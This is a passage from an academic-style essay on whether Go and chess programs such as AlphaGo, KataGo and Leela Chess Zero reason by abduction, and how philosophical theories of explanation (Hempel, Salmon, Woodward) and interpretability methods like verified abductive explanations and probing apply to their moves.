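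The policy still has its own output after the merger, much as in the option Park thought unlikely. Anyone can still read that output alongside the value, as Park did for the game with Fan Hui.

To measure the effect of combining policy and value in one network, Silver and colleagues compared four designs, with policy and value either separate or combined, and with either the older or the newer type of layer. They trained all four on the same two million self-play games, attached each to AlphaGo Zero's search, and had the resulting players compete at five seconds a move. Combining policy and value made the network slightly worse at predicting moves but better at predicting winners. It also raised playing strength by about 600 points on the Elo rating scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games and a 600-point lead means winning about 97%.

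Some of that gain came from speed, since a program that computes one stack of layers can search more in five seconds than a program that computes two. The DeepMind team thought it mattered more that layers serving both tasks learn features that are useful in general.

Park takes the slightly worse move prediction as a loss of abductive ability, and so as a sign that the critic may have had a point. He proposes that researchers who want explainable AI should consider separating the networks again. But the experiment measured move prediction as the share of positions from recorded games in which the network's first choice matched the human professional's move, so a program's score can fall because it has become better at Go.

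In an example from the same paper, DeepMind trained two networks of the same design, one on human games and the other through self-play. The human-trained network matched the professionals' moves 54.3% of the time and the self-taught one 49.0%, yet within a day the self-taught program was beating the human-trained one.

Those two figures suggest that if people lost something useful, they lost it when DeepMind stopped training on human games. Park's example is striking because AlphaGo's policy predicted what people would play and its value predicted who would win, so the gap between them showed where good play departs from human habit. AlphaGo Zero's policy learns from the program's own searches, so it no longer indicates what a person would do. KataGo's "human prior" makes that comparison possible again without separating the merged policy and value networks.

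### Park's history and the charge of intent

Most of Park's history agrees with the DeepMind papers. He infers that AlphaGo Master, the version that beat leading professionals 60–0 online in January 2017, already had a merged network, and the AlphaGo Zero paper confirms it. He says that AlphaGo Zero beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, but it was Master, according to Silver and Hassabis (2017) in *AlphaGo Zero*. The error doesn't affect the argument, because both versions had the merged design. Park also suggests that chess may have been solved by brute force, but the 2016 paper describes exhaustive search as infeasible in chess as well as Go.

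A more important omission is that the value network supplied only half of each position's evaluation in AlphaGo, and quick playouts supplied the rest. Silver and colleagues found that this mixture won at least 95% of its games against the other variants they tried. AlphaGo then chose its move based on visit counts, so if anything in AlphaGo corresponds to IBE, it is the whole search and not the value network alone.

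One of the journal's referees pointed out a separate problem with the charge that DeepMind acted on purpose. DeepMind chose the merged design on purpose, but if the programs became less explainable as a result, that may have been an unintended side effect. Park prints this objection in a note and admits that he cannot answer it. Silver and Hassabis write that combining the networks made the program more efficient to train and run, which supports the referee's reading.

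The argument also needs a reason to think that the old division of labour made AlphaGo explainable, and Park concedes that he has never proved AlphaGo more explainable than its successors. Knowing that one part proposes and another assesses shows a player how the program is organised, but not why the policy gave the invasion 35% or why the value network gave it 54%, which are the numbers players have trouble interpreting.

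It is also unclear why a program that reasons by abduction should be easier to explain than one that doesn't. A professional who can say only that a move "felt right" has presumably reasoned too. Engineers can explain everything a pocket calculator does, even though it does no abduction. Park does suggest separating explainability as such from "explainability-in-use", which depends on who is explaining what to whom.

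### Whether a move can be a hypothesis

The comparison with abduction and IBE might hold whether or not the charge against DeepMind is right. In Peirce's schema, the reasoner starts from a surprising fact and comes to suspect something that would account for it, whereas AlphaGo starts from a position in which it has to move. Invading the corner is an action, so it is neither true nor false, and it doesn't account for anything.

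The move can be restated as a claim, such as "the invasion is the best move here". But a conclusion reached by abduction has to explain the evidence, and this claim doesn't explain features of the position, such as a weakness in White's corner, though those features might explain why the invasion is best.

Comparing the value network to IBE raises a similar problem. The 54% is a forecast based on what the network learned from millions of earlier positions and their results. AlphaGo also chooses between possible moves, rather than between rival explanations of the same evidence as in IBE.

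| | Abduction | IBE | AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A surprising fact | Evidence and rival explanations | A position with a move to choose |
| What the reasoner or program considers | Claims that would account for the fact | Claims that would account for the evidence | Legal moves |
| Basis for ranking them | Promise and cost of testing | How well each one explains | Visits in the search, guided by policy and value |
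| Result | A hypothesis to test | A belief | A move |

Park could answer that he only means a similarity of function, since one part generates and the other evaluates. That similarity is real, but many other systems share it. A car's navigation system generates a few routes, estimates how long each will take and recommends the fastest, and the route it recommends doesn't explain anything.

AlphaGo resembles Peirce's account more closely in the kind of moves its search needed. The search worked better with the policy that imitated human players than with the stronger one improved by self-play. Silver and colleagues supposed that this was because people consider a varied range of promising moves, while the improved policy concentrates on a single best one. The search needed moves worth trying, even if most of them would turn out to be wrong, which is roughly what Peirce asked of a hypothesis.

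Rocco Gangle, a philosopher whom Park quotes at length, thinks that training a network is closer to induction than to abduction. A network that learns to tell cats from dogs generalises from examples and explains nothing. Gangle finds the abduction in how people use the trained network. They apply it to new cases that differ from its training data, betting that it will work there, and in that sense the network as a whole is a hypothesis. Gangle adds that the network does not understand itself in this way, though the people who train it and work with it may.

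This seems right, and it fits the match in Seoul. DeepMind's engineers were in effect testing the hypothesis that their network could judge positions that arise against a player of Lee Sedol's strength, and in the fourth game they found one that it misjudged. Park thinks Gangle agrees with him that abduction and IBE both have a place inside a single network. But Gangle's hypothesis is one that people hold about a network, so it is no reason to think that the network itself forms hypotheses.

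### Induction and locked games

Medianovskyi and Pietarinen (2022), in *On Explainable AI and Abductive Inference*, argue that machine learning does not involve real abduction. They say it has been inductive from the start, because it generalises from large samples. They think this also limits explainable AI, the field that tries to get AI systems to explain their outputs.

One method of explaining an AI's output scores each part of the input by how much it mattered, often as a heat map. Another looks for a small change to the input that would have changed the output. A bank's system might tell an applicant that she would have got the loan if she were the same age but had a higher degree. This may be true of the system, but she can't act on it, because the degree would take years and she would be older by the time she had it. It takes some common sense to see that this is a poor answer.

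In Go, the first method might highlight the stones that most affected the program's move, and the second might show that the program would have played elsewhere if one white stone had been missing. A player would still have to work out what the move was for. Medianovskyi and Pietarinen conclude that such methods supply material for an explanation but leave the abduction to the user. Medianovskyi and Pietarinen want future systems to do the abduction themselves.

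They use "abduction" in Peirce's sense, not to mean inference to the best explanation, and above all for the creative sort, which produces new hypotheses instead of filtering existing ones. AlphaGo's policy would count as a filter at most, since the rules of Go determine the legal moves before the policy ranks them.

Their case against current systems depends heavily on how those systems learn, which does not settle what a system can do once it has learned. People also learn chess largely by generalising from games, and then form hypotheses about positions they have never seen. Peirce thought the human instinct for guessing came from evolution, which does no reasoning. Medianovskyi and Pietarinen seem to leave room for this. They call for further study of whether self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data, could reach the creative kind of abduction.

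Lorenzo Magnani, a philosopher at the University of Pavia, is more willing to find abduction in games but thinks it is a poor kind. When players read ahead, they imagine a better position that might arise from the present one and choose a move that could lead to it. Magnani (2019), in *AlphaGo, Locked Strategies, and Eco-Cognitive Openness*, counts this as abduction, which partly answers the objection that a move is not a hypothesis. But he calls the strategies "locked" because they only rearrange the same elements. The kinds of stone and the shape of the board stay fixed throughout a game.

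Magnani compares reasoning in Go with medical diagnosis and scientific discovery. Doctors choose from a list of known diseases, but research can add to the list and new instruments can provide new kinds of evidence. Scientists are freer still, since they can draw on analogies, thought experiments and mathematics from any field. In Go, only the strategies can improve. Magnani thinks this is why programs can imitate good Go play more easily than scientific discovery.

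If this is a limit, it applies equally to human players and programs. Lee Sedol's move 78 used the same stones and board as AlphaGo's Move 37, so the argument gives no reason to say that Lee reasoned by abduction and AlphaGo did not. The claim about ease also benefits from hindsight, because when AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in 2015, people had expected such a result to be at least ten years away.

### Programs that put hypotheses into words

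A language model, the program behind a chatbot, avoids one difficulty with Go programs because it can state a hypothesis in a sentence. It learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and it writes by repeatedly choosing a likely token.

*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models only appear to reason by abduction. Much of the text models learn from was written by people explaining things, so a likely continuation often has the form of an explanation. Asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may suggest a weak battery or thickened oil and then settle on the battery. A mechanic might give the same answer after weighing the causes, but on this account the model has only produced the sentences that usually follow such a question.

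The paper supports this mainly with examples of how models fail. Models have invented medical syndromes, studies and a body part. They tend to offer an explanation when a careful person would ask for more information, which the paper calls "over-abduction". Some models solve a puzzle but fail when its wording changes slightly, though the paper acknowledges that research on this is inconsistent.

The paper also answers several objections. It suggests that models do better than people on some reasoning tests because they have met many similar problems in training, like a student who has seen many worked solutions. Newer models write out hidden intermediate steps before they answer, but the paper argues that these steps are predicted tokens too. It also argues that if developers one day add an "abduction engine", that would only confirm that the models had lacked one.

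The last answer makes the thesis hard to refute, because an ordinary language model's success counts as imitation and an improved model's success is credited to the improvement.

The objection that models can't check their explanations is strong, but it concerns testing and accepting hypotheses, which come after abduction in Peirce's sense. Floridi and colleagues themselves write that models seem to perform at least "weak abduction", forming hypotheses without much commitment to them, and they recommend models as a source of ideas for people to check. Their case is therefore stronger against IBE than against Peirce's abduction.

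Their other main reason is that the process inside the model is statistical. But they also point out that whether a process counts as random can depend on how it is described. In their example, Jones wears a suit on exactly those days when his morning coin toss comes up heads. His clothes look random to anyone who doesn't know about the coin and completely predictable to anyone who does. Similarly, "it predicts the next token" may correctly describe a model and still leave open whether the model is reasoning. A correct description of a chess player's neurons would leave the same question open about the player.

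The mathematical results that AI systems found in 2026 count against part of this view. Floridi and colleagues expected the appearance of reasoning to break down on truly novel problems, but a model has since helped to find a counterexample to the long-standing Jacobian conjecture in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao described the counterexample in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) as extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Nobody had written the answer down, so the model cannot have been repeating a solution it had seen. It may have recombined ideas from its training, as Floridi and colleagues allow that models can, but mathematicians also work from ideas they have read.

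This success is better evidence that the programs can propose ideas than that they can produce explanations. A counterexample proves that a conjecture is false without necessarily showing why. Mathematics also has unusually good checks, so a system can succeed even if it makes many bad guesses for each good one, whereas a doctor who relies on a model's diagnosis has no such check.

### What would decide the matter

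Part of the disagreement is about what "abduction" means. If it only means producing a hypothesis worth testing, a program can be judged by its output alone, and language models can already do it. If it also requires some grasp of why the hypothesis would explain the fact, researchers have to find out how the program produced its output.

Researchers could begin with a fact whose explanation is nowhere in the training data, such as a fault that engineers have planted in a newly designed machine. A system that reasons by abduction should suggest causes that would produce the fault, and it should favor trying promising, inexpensive tests first. To show that it can also do inference to the best explanation, it would have to drop a hypothesis when a test goes against it, and decline to choose when no hypothesis fits well enough.

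Even if the results were good, the system might only be imitating the way engineers write about faults. To rule that out, researchers would need to find the internal features that seem to represent a particular cause, alter them, and check whether the symptoms the system predicts and the tests it asks for change to fit the altered cause. If they do, the hypothesis is guiding the system's behaviour, but if only the wording of the explanation changes, it probably isn't.

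The first part of this test does not apply to a Go program like KataGo, because the program has no output in which to state a hypothesis. The second part could still apply, but researchers would have to find something inside the program that amounts to a claim about the position, for example that White's corner is weak, and show that the program proposes the invasion because of it. Neither the policy's 35% nor the value network's 54% is evidence of such a claim.

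People can explain the program's moves even if no such claim exists. The radio signal that Penzias and Wilson picked up had an explanation, although a signal cannot reason.

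## Explaining a move by laws, derivations and probabilities

Philosophers of science disagree about what an explanation is, so whether a machine's move has one depends partly on which theory is right. In *Explaining Go*, Garrett (2023) examines what several leading theories imply for moves by programs like AlphaGo and KataGo, and reaches a somewhat pessimistic conclusion. Garrett begins with theories that tie explanation to laws and probabilities. On these theories, we explain an event by showing that it had to happen or was likely, or at least by showing what made it more or less likely.

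### Deriving the move

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, held that we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and the conditions that held at the time. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological account, where "nomological" means roughly "lawful". It has a simple layout:

$$
\begin{array}{ll}
L_1, L_2, \ldots, L_r & \text{(general laws)} \\
C_1, C_2, \ldots, C_k & \text{(conditions)} \\
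\hline
E & \text{(the event to be explained)}
\end{array}
$$

Their first example is a mercury thermometer in hot water, whose column drops for a moment before it rises. The laws are that glass and mercury expand when heated, mercury much more than glass, and that heat passes slowly through glass. The conditions are that a glass tube of mercury has just gone into hot water. It follows that the tube expands first, which lowers the column, and the column rises once the heat reaches the mercury.

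Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for a sound explanation:

1. The event follows logically from the premises.
2. The premises include at least one general law, and the deduction fails without it.
3. Observation or experiment could test the premises.
4. The premises are true. It isn't enough that the evidence supported them at the time.

The earlier worked example, in which a program passes over its favourite and plays an outsider, fits this layout well.

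| Part of the layout | In the worked example |
|---|---|
| Laws | At each step the program tries the move with the highest score, and at the end it plays the move with the most visits |
| Conditions | The position; the network's weights, which fix the priors (60% and 1%) and the evaluations (0.50 and 0.58); *c* = 1.5; a search of 2,459 simulations |
| Event | The program plays the outsider |

A real program may need more conditions. If it makes random choices, the premises have to include the random seed, the number from which the computer generates those choices. If it spreads its search over several processors, tiny differences in timing can also affect the move. But once the premises include everything that affects the program, they entail its move. Such a derivation exists for every move, including Move 37 and AlphaGo's mistakes in the fourth game in Seoul, so on this account every move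 has an explanation in principle.

The conditions have to be very specific. According to the blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, two copies of AlphaGo trained separately on the same human games need not both play the move, because training is partly random. The fact that AlphaGo learned from these games by this method therefore doesn't entail P10. The derivation also needs AlphaGo's weights, which DeepMind never released. Anyone can derive P10 from KataGo's weights, but that explains why KataGo would play it. As an explanation of AlphaGo's choice, it fails the fourth condition.

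One could also object that a rule in a computer program isn't a law. Hempel contrasted the law that gases expand when heated under constant pressure with the coincidence that every member of a certain school board is bald. The program's rule seems closer to the law, because it determines what the program would do in positions it has never been given. It does have exceptions, since computers crash, but so do many generalisations in biology and economics. Anyone who insists on laws of nature can use the physics of the chip instead and treat the code as part of the initial conditions.

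Hempel and Oppenheim thought that explanation and prediction have the same form, and that an explanation is fully adequate only if someone could have used it to predict the event. The derivation passes this test, because an engineer with an exact copy of AlphaGo, including its seed and timing, could have predicted P10 before AlphaGo played it. But the engineer would have made the prediction by running the copy, and might have been as puzzled by the move as the commentators were.

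The explanations that players give each other do much worse. In the chess example, the expert concluded that White's king moved to avoid a check along the diagonal. Nobody could have predicted the king move from that alone, because a bishop on the diagonal would also have stopped the check. Hempel and Oppenheim would call this explanation incomplete, just as they called it incomplete to blame a car accident on a burst tyre without giving the laws and other conditions that made the car turn over. Oddly, the incomplete explanation is the one a chess student would want.

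### Valid derivations that explain nothing

The best-known objections are cases that meet all four conditions and still don't explain anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a flagpole. We can deduce the length of its shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and this explains the shadow. But we can also deduce the height of the pole from the length of the shadow, and the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall.

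Derivations about a program can also go from effect to cause. With the settings of the worked example, the program plays the outsider only if the search runs past 2,458 simulations, so we can deduce from that move that the search ran longer than that. The move is good evidence of the search's length but doesn't explain it, since the search ran that long because the operator let it.

Saying that a move is good because the program chose it is a mistake similar to explaining a flagpole's height by the length of its shadow. Suppose an exact solver has confirmed that KataGo, given enough search, always finds a winning move in a certain class of small endgames. If KataGo then chooses a move in one of these endgames after enough search, we can deduce that the move wins. Its choice is an excellent reason to believe that the move wins, but it doesn't explain why, since the move would win even if KataGo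 had never analyzed the position.

Other objections concern premises that make no difference to the outcome. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, gives the example of John Jones, who regularly takes his wife's birth control pills. No man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, so it follows that Jones doesn't become pregnant. The deduction is sound, but the pills have nothing to do with why he doesn't become pregnant. Salmon credits the philosopher Henry Kyburg with a similar case, in which someone casts a dissolving spell on table salt and then explains why it dissolved in water by citing the spell.

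We could likewise derive the outsider from a rule about searches that run on a Thursday. That premise is easy to spot and remove, but others are not. The full derivation of a Go move includes the contents of all 361 points and every weight in the network. Some of the stones on the board may have had no effect on the choice, and the derivation doesn't show which.

### The fewest inputs that guarantee a move

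In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018), the computer scientists Alexey Ignatiev, Nina Narodytska and Joao Marques-Silva proposed a method for removing unnecessary premises. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) defines an abductive explanation of a program's output as a set of the program's inputs whose values guarantee that output, whatever values the other inputs take. The set must also contain no input that could be removed without losing this guarantee.

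Suppose a toy Go program defends a corner in two situations: when White threatens to capture something there, and when Black is ahead and nothing else on the board is urgent. In the present position all three facts hold, and the program defends. The threat alone guarantees this move, so it is an abductive explanation. The other two facts also guarantee it, but only together, so the pair is a second abductive explanation.

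Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, use a case with the same structure to distinguish two senses of "smallest". Both sets are *minimal*, because removing any input from either one would stop it from being an explanation. Only the threat is *minimum*, because no other explanation has fewer inputs. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) also allows one output to have several explanations of different sizes. A user who sees only the shortest would not learn that the program would have defended even without the threat.

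The name comes from logic. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a general problem that logicians call abduction, which is to find hypotheses that are consistent with a theory and, together with it, entail an observation. Here the theory is a description of the program, the observation is its output, and the hypotheses are the values of its inputs. This is further from Peirce than the name suggests, because we already know the inputs and don't have to guess them. It is much closer to Hempel and Oppenheim's account, with the program as the law and as few conditions as possible.

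This rules out the pills as an explanation of why John Jones doesn't become pregnant, as long as they sometimes fail, because then only his being male guarantees the outcome. If the pills never failed, taking them would also guarantee it and would count as a second abductive explanation. Requiring a minimal set removes premises that add nothing to the guarantee, but it doesn't identify which of two sufficient conditions was responsible for the outcome.

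These explanations also take a lot of computation. The usual method starts with every input fixed and frees them one at a time. After each one, a verifier (software that proves facts about a network) searches for a change to the freed inputs that would alter the output. The input stays free if the verifier proves that no such change exists, and goes into the explanation if it finds one. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) attributes the slowness of one leading tool, VeriX, to running a separate query for each input. The time each query takes can grow exponentially with the size of the network. If the verifier runs out of time, the input usually goes into the explanation whether or not it matters.

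*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) measured how quickly the required computation grows. The networks recognise handwritten digits in images of 784 pixels, and the guarantee covers only limited changes in brightness. Network size here means the number of activations, the units that make a network's calculations non-linear.

| Activations in the network | Average time per image | Average pixels in the explanation |
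|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 seconds | 71 |
| 100 | 48 seconds | 83 |
| about 25,000 | 10 minutes | 255 |
| about 230,000 | 74 minutes | 457 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the allowed change in brightness varied and the last row averages only three images. Even so, an explanation that includes more than half the picture isn't much use. On the largest network, the verifier found a change that mattered for about 207 of the 457 pixels and timed out on the rest.

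Other researchers save time by accepting rougher answers. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) runs the proofs on a shrunken version of the network. Boumazouza and colleagues replace exact proofs with safe estimates, which let them free many inputs at once. On one network that recognises traffic signs, this cut the average time from 185 seconds to 7 and gave slightly smaller explanations. They also produced what they believe are the first such explanations for a residual network, the type AlphaGo Zero uses. Their residual network was small, whereas the smaller version of AlphaGo Zero has about 3.6 million activations in its shared layers, and its search runs the network many times for each move.

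Go has a further difficulty that faster computers wouldn't remove. If the explanation leaves one corner of the board free, the guarantee has to hold for every arrangement of stones in that corner. In some of those arrangements, a large group is about to die, and the program would play there instead of at P10. So the smallest set of points that guarantees P10 probably covers most of the board. Researchers could allow only small changes, such as adding or removing one stone, but then the explanation would guarantee much less.

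*The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2020) argues that the explanations AI researchers produce are incommensurable with the kinds that philosophers of science discuss. That seems too strong here, since an abductive explanation and a description of the program together meet Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions about as well as any derivation of a program's output could. But a Go player would get little from the abductive explanation, because it lists the points P10 depended on and leaves out what the stones on those points were doing.

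### Improbable for people, probable for the program

Many general truths hold only most of the time, so they don't entail any particular event. Hempel gave a second account of explanation for these cases, which he called inductive-statistical. For example, John Jones takes penicillin for a streptococcus infection and recovers quickly, as almost everyone with that infection who takes penicillin does. On Hempel's account, these facts about penicillin explain Jones's recovery because they make it highly probable.

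The probability of a move depends on the group we compare it to. Among strong human players, Move 37 had a probability of about one in 10,000, so we could not explain it by saying that a strong player was choosing. Suppose DeepMind had restarted AlphaGo's search from the same position 100 times, and AlphaGo had chosen the same move, P10, 95 times. The move would then have been highly probable for AlphaGo, and we could explain it by saying that AlphaGo was choosing.

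These two figures are compatible. Hempel required anyone giving such an explanation to use all the relevant evidence, so someone who knows that AlphaGo was playing has to take that into account. The human figure is still useful because it measures how surprising the move was. In Peirce's schema, P10 is surprising relative to human play but would be a matter of course if the player were AlphaGo. A spectator who didn't know who was playing Black could reasonably have suspected a machine.

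If we add everything else that affects the program, the probability rises to 100% and the explanation becomes a deduction again. The inductive-statistical account is therefore most useful to people who know the program only in part, which is nearly everyone. But Hempel's account allows no explanation of a move that was more likely not to happen. For example, KataGo's policy gives Move 37, at P10, a prior of roughly 25%. If a program drew its moves at random from that policy and played P10, the account could not explain the move.

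The same goes for Lee Sedol's move 78, which had the same odds as Move 37. If only probable events have explanations, we can't explain the best human moves by citing the players' skill, because even very skilled players would rarely find such moves.

Salmon thought the demand for high probability was a mistake. His example is paresis, a disease that affects only people with untreated latent syphilis, and only a small percentage of them. Yet the syphilis correctly explains a case of paresis, because it made the disease much more likely than it is for people in general. High probability isn't enough to explain an outcome either. Almost all colds clear up within a week of taking vitamin C, but they clear up just as often without it.

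### What makes a difference to winning

Salmon proposed that an explanation should collect the facts that change the probability of an event, whether or not the final probability is high. On this account, called statistical relevance, a move would help to explain a win if

$$P(\text{win} \mid \text{position, move}) \neq P(\text{win} \mid \text{position})$$

In words, the chance of winning from the position after this move differs from the chance of winning from the position in general.

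A full explanation gives the overall probability of the event, divides the cases into groups with different probabilities, and identifies the group that the present case belongs to. The division is complete when no further fact would change the probability within any group. In the worked example, the program always plays the outsider in searches that run past 2,458 simulations and never in searches that stop earlier. The day of the week doesn't change the probability in either group, so the explanation leaves out the fact that it was Thursday.

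For wins, suppose evenly matched players play 1,000 games. Each game starts from a position where it is Black's turn and one of Black's groups is in danger. Black saves the group at once in half the games and plays elsewhere in the other half. Afterwards we check whether Black's move was KataGo's first choice, which the players could not see.

| Black's move | Games | Wins for Black | Share won |
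|---|---|---|---|
| Saves the group, KataGo's first choice | 360 | 216 | 60% |
| Saves the group, not KataGo's first choice | 140 | 84 | 60% |
| Elsewhere, KataGo's first choice | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| Elsewhere, not KataGo's first choice | 460 | 184 | 40% |

Black wins 50% of the games overall but 58% of the 400 in which the move was KataGo's first choice. KataGo's approval is therefore statistically relevant to winning. But among the games in which Black saves the group, Black wins 60% whether KataGo approves or not. Salmon, following Reichenbach, says in such a case that one fact *screens off* another. Saving the group (*D*) screens off KataGo's approval (*C*) from winning (*W*) because

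$$P(W \mid C, D) = P(W \mid D) \neq P(W \mid C)$$

or 60% = 60% ≠ 58%. It doesn't work the other way round, because among KataGo's first choices Black still wins more often by saving the group. Salmon illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Michael Scriven, in which a barometer's reading drops before a storm. The fall in air pressure over the whole area screens off the barometer, so the barometer drops out of the explanation. In these games KataGo's approval is like the barometer reading, and this gives a clear reason to reject "because the program likes it" as an explanation of the win.

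In real games, KataGo's approval would still predict wins after we had allowed for the safety of one group, because its evaluation depends on much more than that. Researchers could add more features that players recognise and check how much of the program's predictive power is left. The remainder would roughly measure how much the program's evaluation reflects that the players' list had missed.

On this account, if Black saves the group and loses, the explanation of the loss contains the same figures and the same set of games as the explanation of a win would. Salmon accepted this odd result. A more serious problem is that different causes can produce the same statistics. Saving the group may help Black to win, or players who notice the danger may be having a good day and would have won just as often if made to play elsewhere. To tell these possibilities apart, we would have to assign the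 moves at random and let the players continue from there.

The win rates on the screen can't replace the 1,000 games, because they are the program's own estimates. As Egri-Nagy and Törmänen point out, Go has no random factor. From any position, perfect play by both sides leads to a definite result, so a player with perfect knowledge would rate each move only as a win, a draw or a loss. (White gets extra points for moving second, and tournaments usually include a half point to rule out draws.) A win rate of 58% reflects the program's uncertainty and the mistakes it predicts. Salmon's complete division would replace it with 0% or 100%.

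The estimates also depend on what the player might have done instead. In the worked example, the outsider is worth 58% and the favourite 50%. If Black tosses a coin between them, the chance of winning before the choice is 54%, and playing the outsider raises it by four points. If Black chooses in proportion to the policy's priors, the chance beforehand is just over 50%, and the outsider raises it by almost eight points. If Black is certain to play the outsider, the chance is 58% before and after, so the move doesn't raise it, even though the outsider is equally good in all three cases. This may partly explain why KataGo's win rate barely changes after Move 37, since a strong program's estimate for a position already assumes good play.

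### Deriving why a move is good

These accounts work fairly well for explaining why the program chose a move. We know the rule it follows, we can record the conditions, and we can find out which of them made a difference. The accounts are much harder to apply to why the move is good.

For that question, the conclusion of the derivation would have to be something like "P10 is the best move here". The rules of Go entail an answer for every move in every position. An exact solver can deduce it for small endgames by finding a reply to everything the opponent might try, but nobody can do this for a full board. Even where a solver succeeds, its proof may be a huge list of moves and replies, with no statement of what those lines have in common.

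A teacher would rather start from general truths about strategy, for example that it is good to attack a weak group. These would serve as Hempel's laws, and programmers have tried to write them down. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen describe GNU Go, an older program that chose moves with the help of a database of patterns based on human expertise. When it made a tactical mistake, the programmers added a pattern to correct it. But as the patterns multiplied, they interacted unpredictably, and sometimes the program played worse. It was also hard to write patterns that worked in every situation.

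Rules with exceptions can still be useful in explanations, as they are in biology. But we can't deduce that a move is good from a rule that only usually holds, because the position may be an exception. This matters most for moves that puzzle experts, often because they break a rule. Anyone who judged Move 37 by the traditional teaching about pressing from the fifth line would have concluded that it was bad.

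## Explaining a move by causes inside the program

The statistics from the 1,000 imagined games could not show whether saving the group helped Black win, because showing this requires an experiment. Causal theories of explanation are built around experiments, or around the physical connections that experiments reveal. They suit game programs unusually well, because researchers can change any number inside a program and run it again from the same position.

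### Processes, interventions and mechanisms

Salmon later decided that statistics were only a first step. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* contrasts him with Hempel, whose theory deals only with the logical form of an explanation and leaves out any physical connection between an event and the facts that explain it. In a 1984 book, Salmon argued that we explain an event by tracing that connection. We follow the causal processes that led to the event, such as a moving ball or a beam of light, and the points where they met and altered each other.

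By Salmon's test, a causal process can carry a mark, and some things that look like causal processes can't. Suppose a lamp turns in the middle of a round room, so that a spot of light runs along the wall. If someone puts red glass in the beam, the light stays red from the glass to the wall. If someone holds red glass against the wall, the spot turns red as it passes the glass and then turns white again. The beam is therefore a causal process, but the moving spot isn't.

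The test doesn't pick out which parts of a process matter. When a chalked billiard ball hits another ball, it may pass on both momentum and a speck of blue chalk, but only the momentum explains why the second ball moves. This is a serious problem for neural networks, where almost every number feeds into many others, so tracing everything connected to a move would take in most of the program.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation* raises the further problem that absences often seem to be causes. A queen can give checkmate because no black piece guards the square it lands on, but no process connects the missing guard to the checkmate.

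The philosopher James Woodward admired Salmon's project. Woodward, in *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation*, wrote that no general treatment of explanation since Hempel's had interested him more. But his own theory replaces the tracing of processes with a question: if we intervened on X, would Y change? An intervention has to change X without affecting Y by any other route. In notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, X is a cause of Y if for some two values of X

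$$P(Y \mid do(X = x_1)) \neq P(Y \mid do(X = x_2))$$

where *do* means that someone set the value instead of merely observing it.

This account handles the flagpole case, because making the pole taller lengthens its shadow, but lengthening the shadow with a second lamp doesn't change the pole's height. It also rules out the pills as the reason John Jones doesn't become pregnant, since he won't become pregnant if he stops taking them. In the worked example, shortening the search changes the move, but swapping the move afterwards doesn't change how long the search ran. Absences are no harder to handle, since we can put a guard on the empty square and see whether the queen still gives mate.

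A third group of philosophers, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* calls the "new mechanists", explain what a system does in terms of its parts. To explain a clock, they would identify the spring and the gears, describe what each does, and show how their arrangement makes the hands turn at the right speed. This approach fits well with Woodward's test, which can be used to check whether each proposed part does the job attributed to it.

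Researchers can routinely set one unit in a neural network to an exact value, leave the rest of the network alone, and rerun it on the same input. Biologists can rarely do the same with a nerve cell in a brain. It is still hard to decide which of the millions of possible changes to try and to work out what the results mean.

### Four methods and one chess puzzle

Much of this research uses the policy network of Leela Chess Zero without any search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a version with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. This version has a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess, even when it evaluates only the current position.

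For each of the 64 squares, the network keeps a list of 768 numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. Components called attention heads move information between squares, and a feed-forward step then processes each square separately. At the end, the policy head computes each move's probability from the activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. A researcher can therefore alter the activations for a single square, such as h4, without altering those for the other squares.

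In one puzzle that Jenner and colleagues used, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6, where Black has to take it with a pawn. White then moves a rook to h4 with checkmate. We want to know whether the network picks the knight move because of the rook move that follows, or only because the position resembles others in which such sacrifices work.

In probing, researchers train a small separate program, the probe, to predict something from the activations, such as where White's next piece will land after Black's reply. If the probe does well on new positions, the activations contain that information. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) used probes on two Go policy networks, with 10,000 annotated games as a guide. The probes found simple patterns of stones in the early layers and detected the terms players use most easily in the later ones.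 *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes a similar search for human chess concepts.

A probe can't show that the network uses what the probe finds, because its reading may only accompany the network's behavior, as a barometer's reading accompanies a storm without causing it. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes this distinction and describes a case where the network did use the information. Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained a network on records of moves in the board game Othello. When they changed its internal record of the board but not the list of moves, its predictions shifted to fit the altered board. But *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) found only a weak link between what the probe read and the moves the model made in other models that learn from move records. When attackers steered a model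 into illegal moves, the probe still tracked the real board better than the model's own moves did. The two cases would look much the same from the probes alone.

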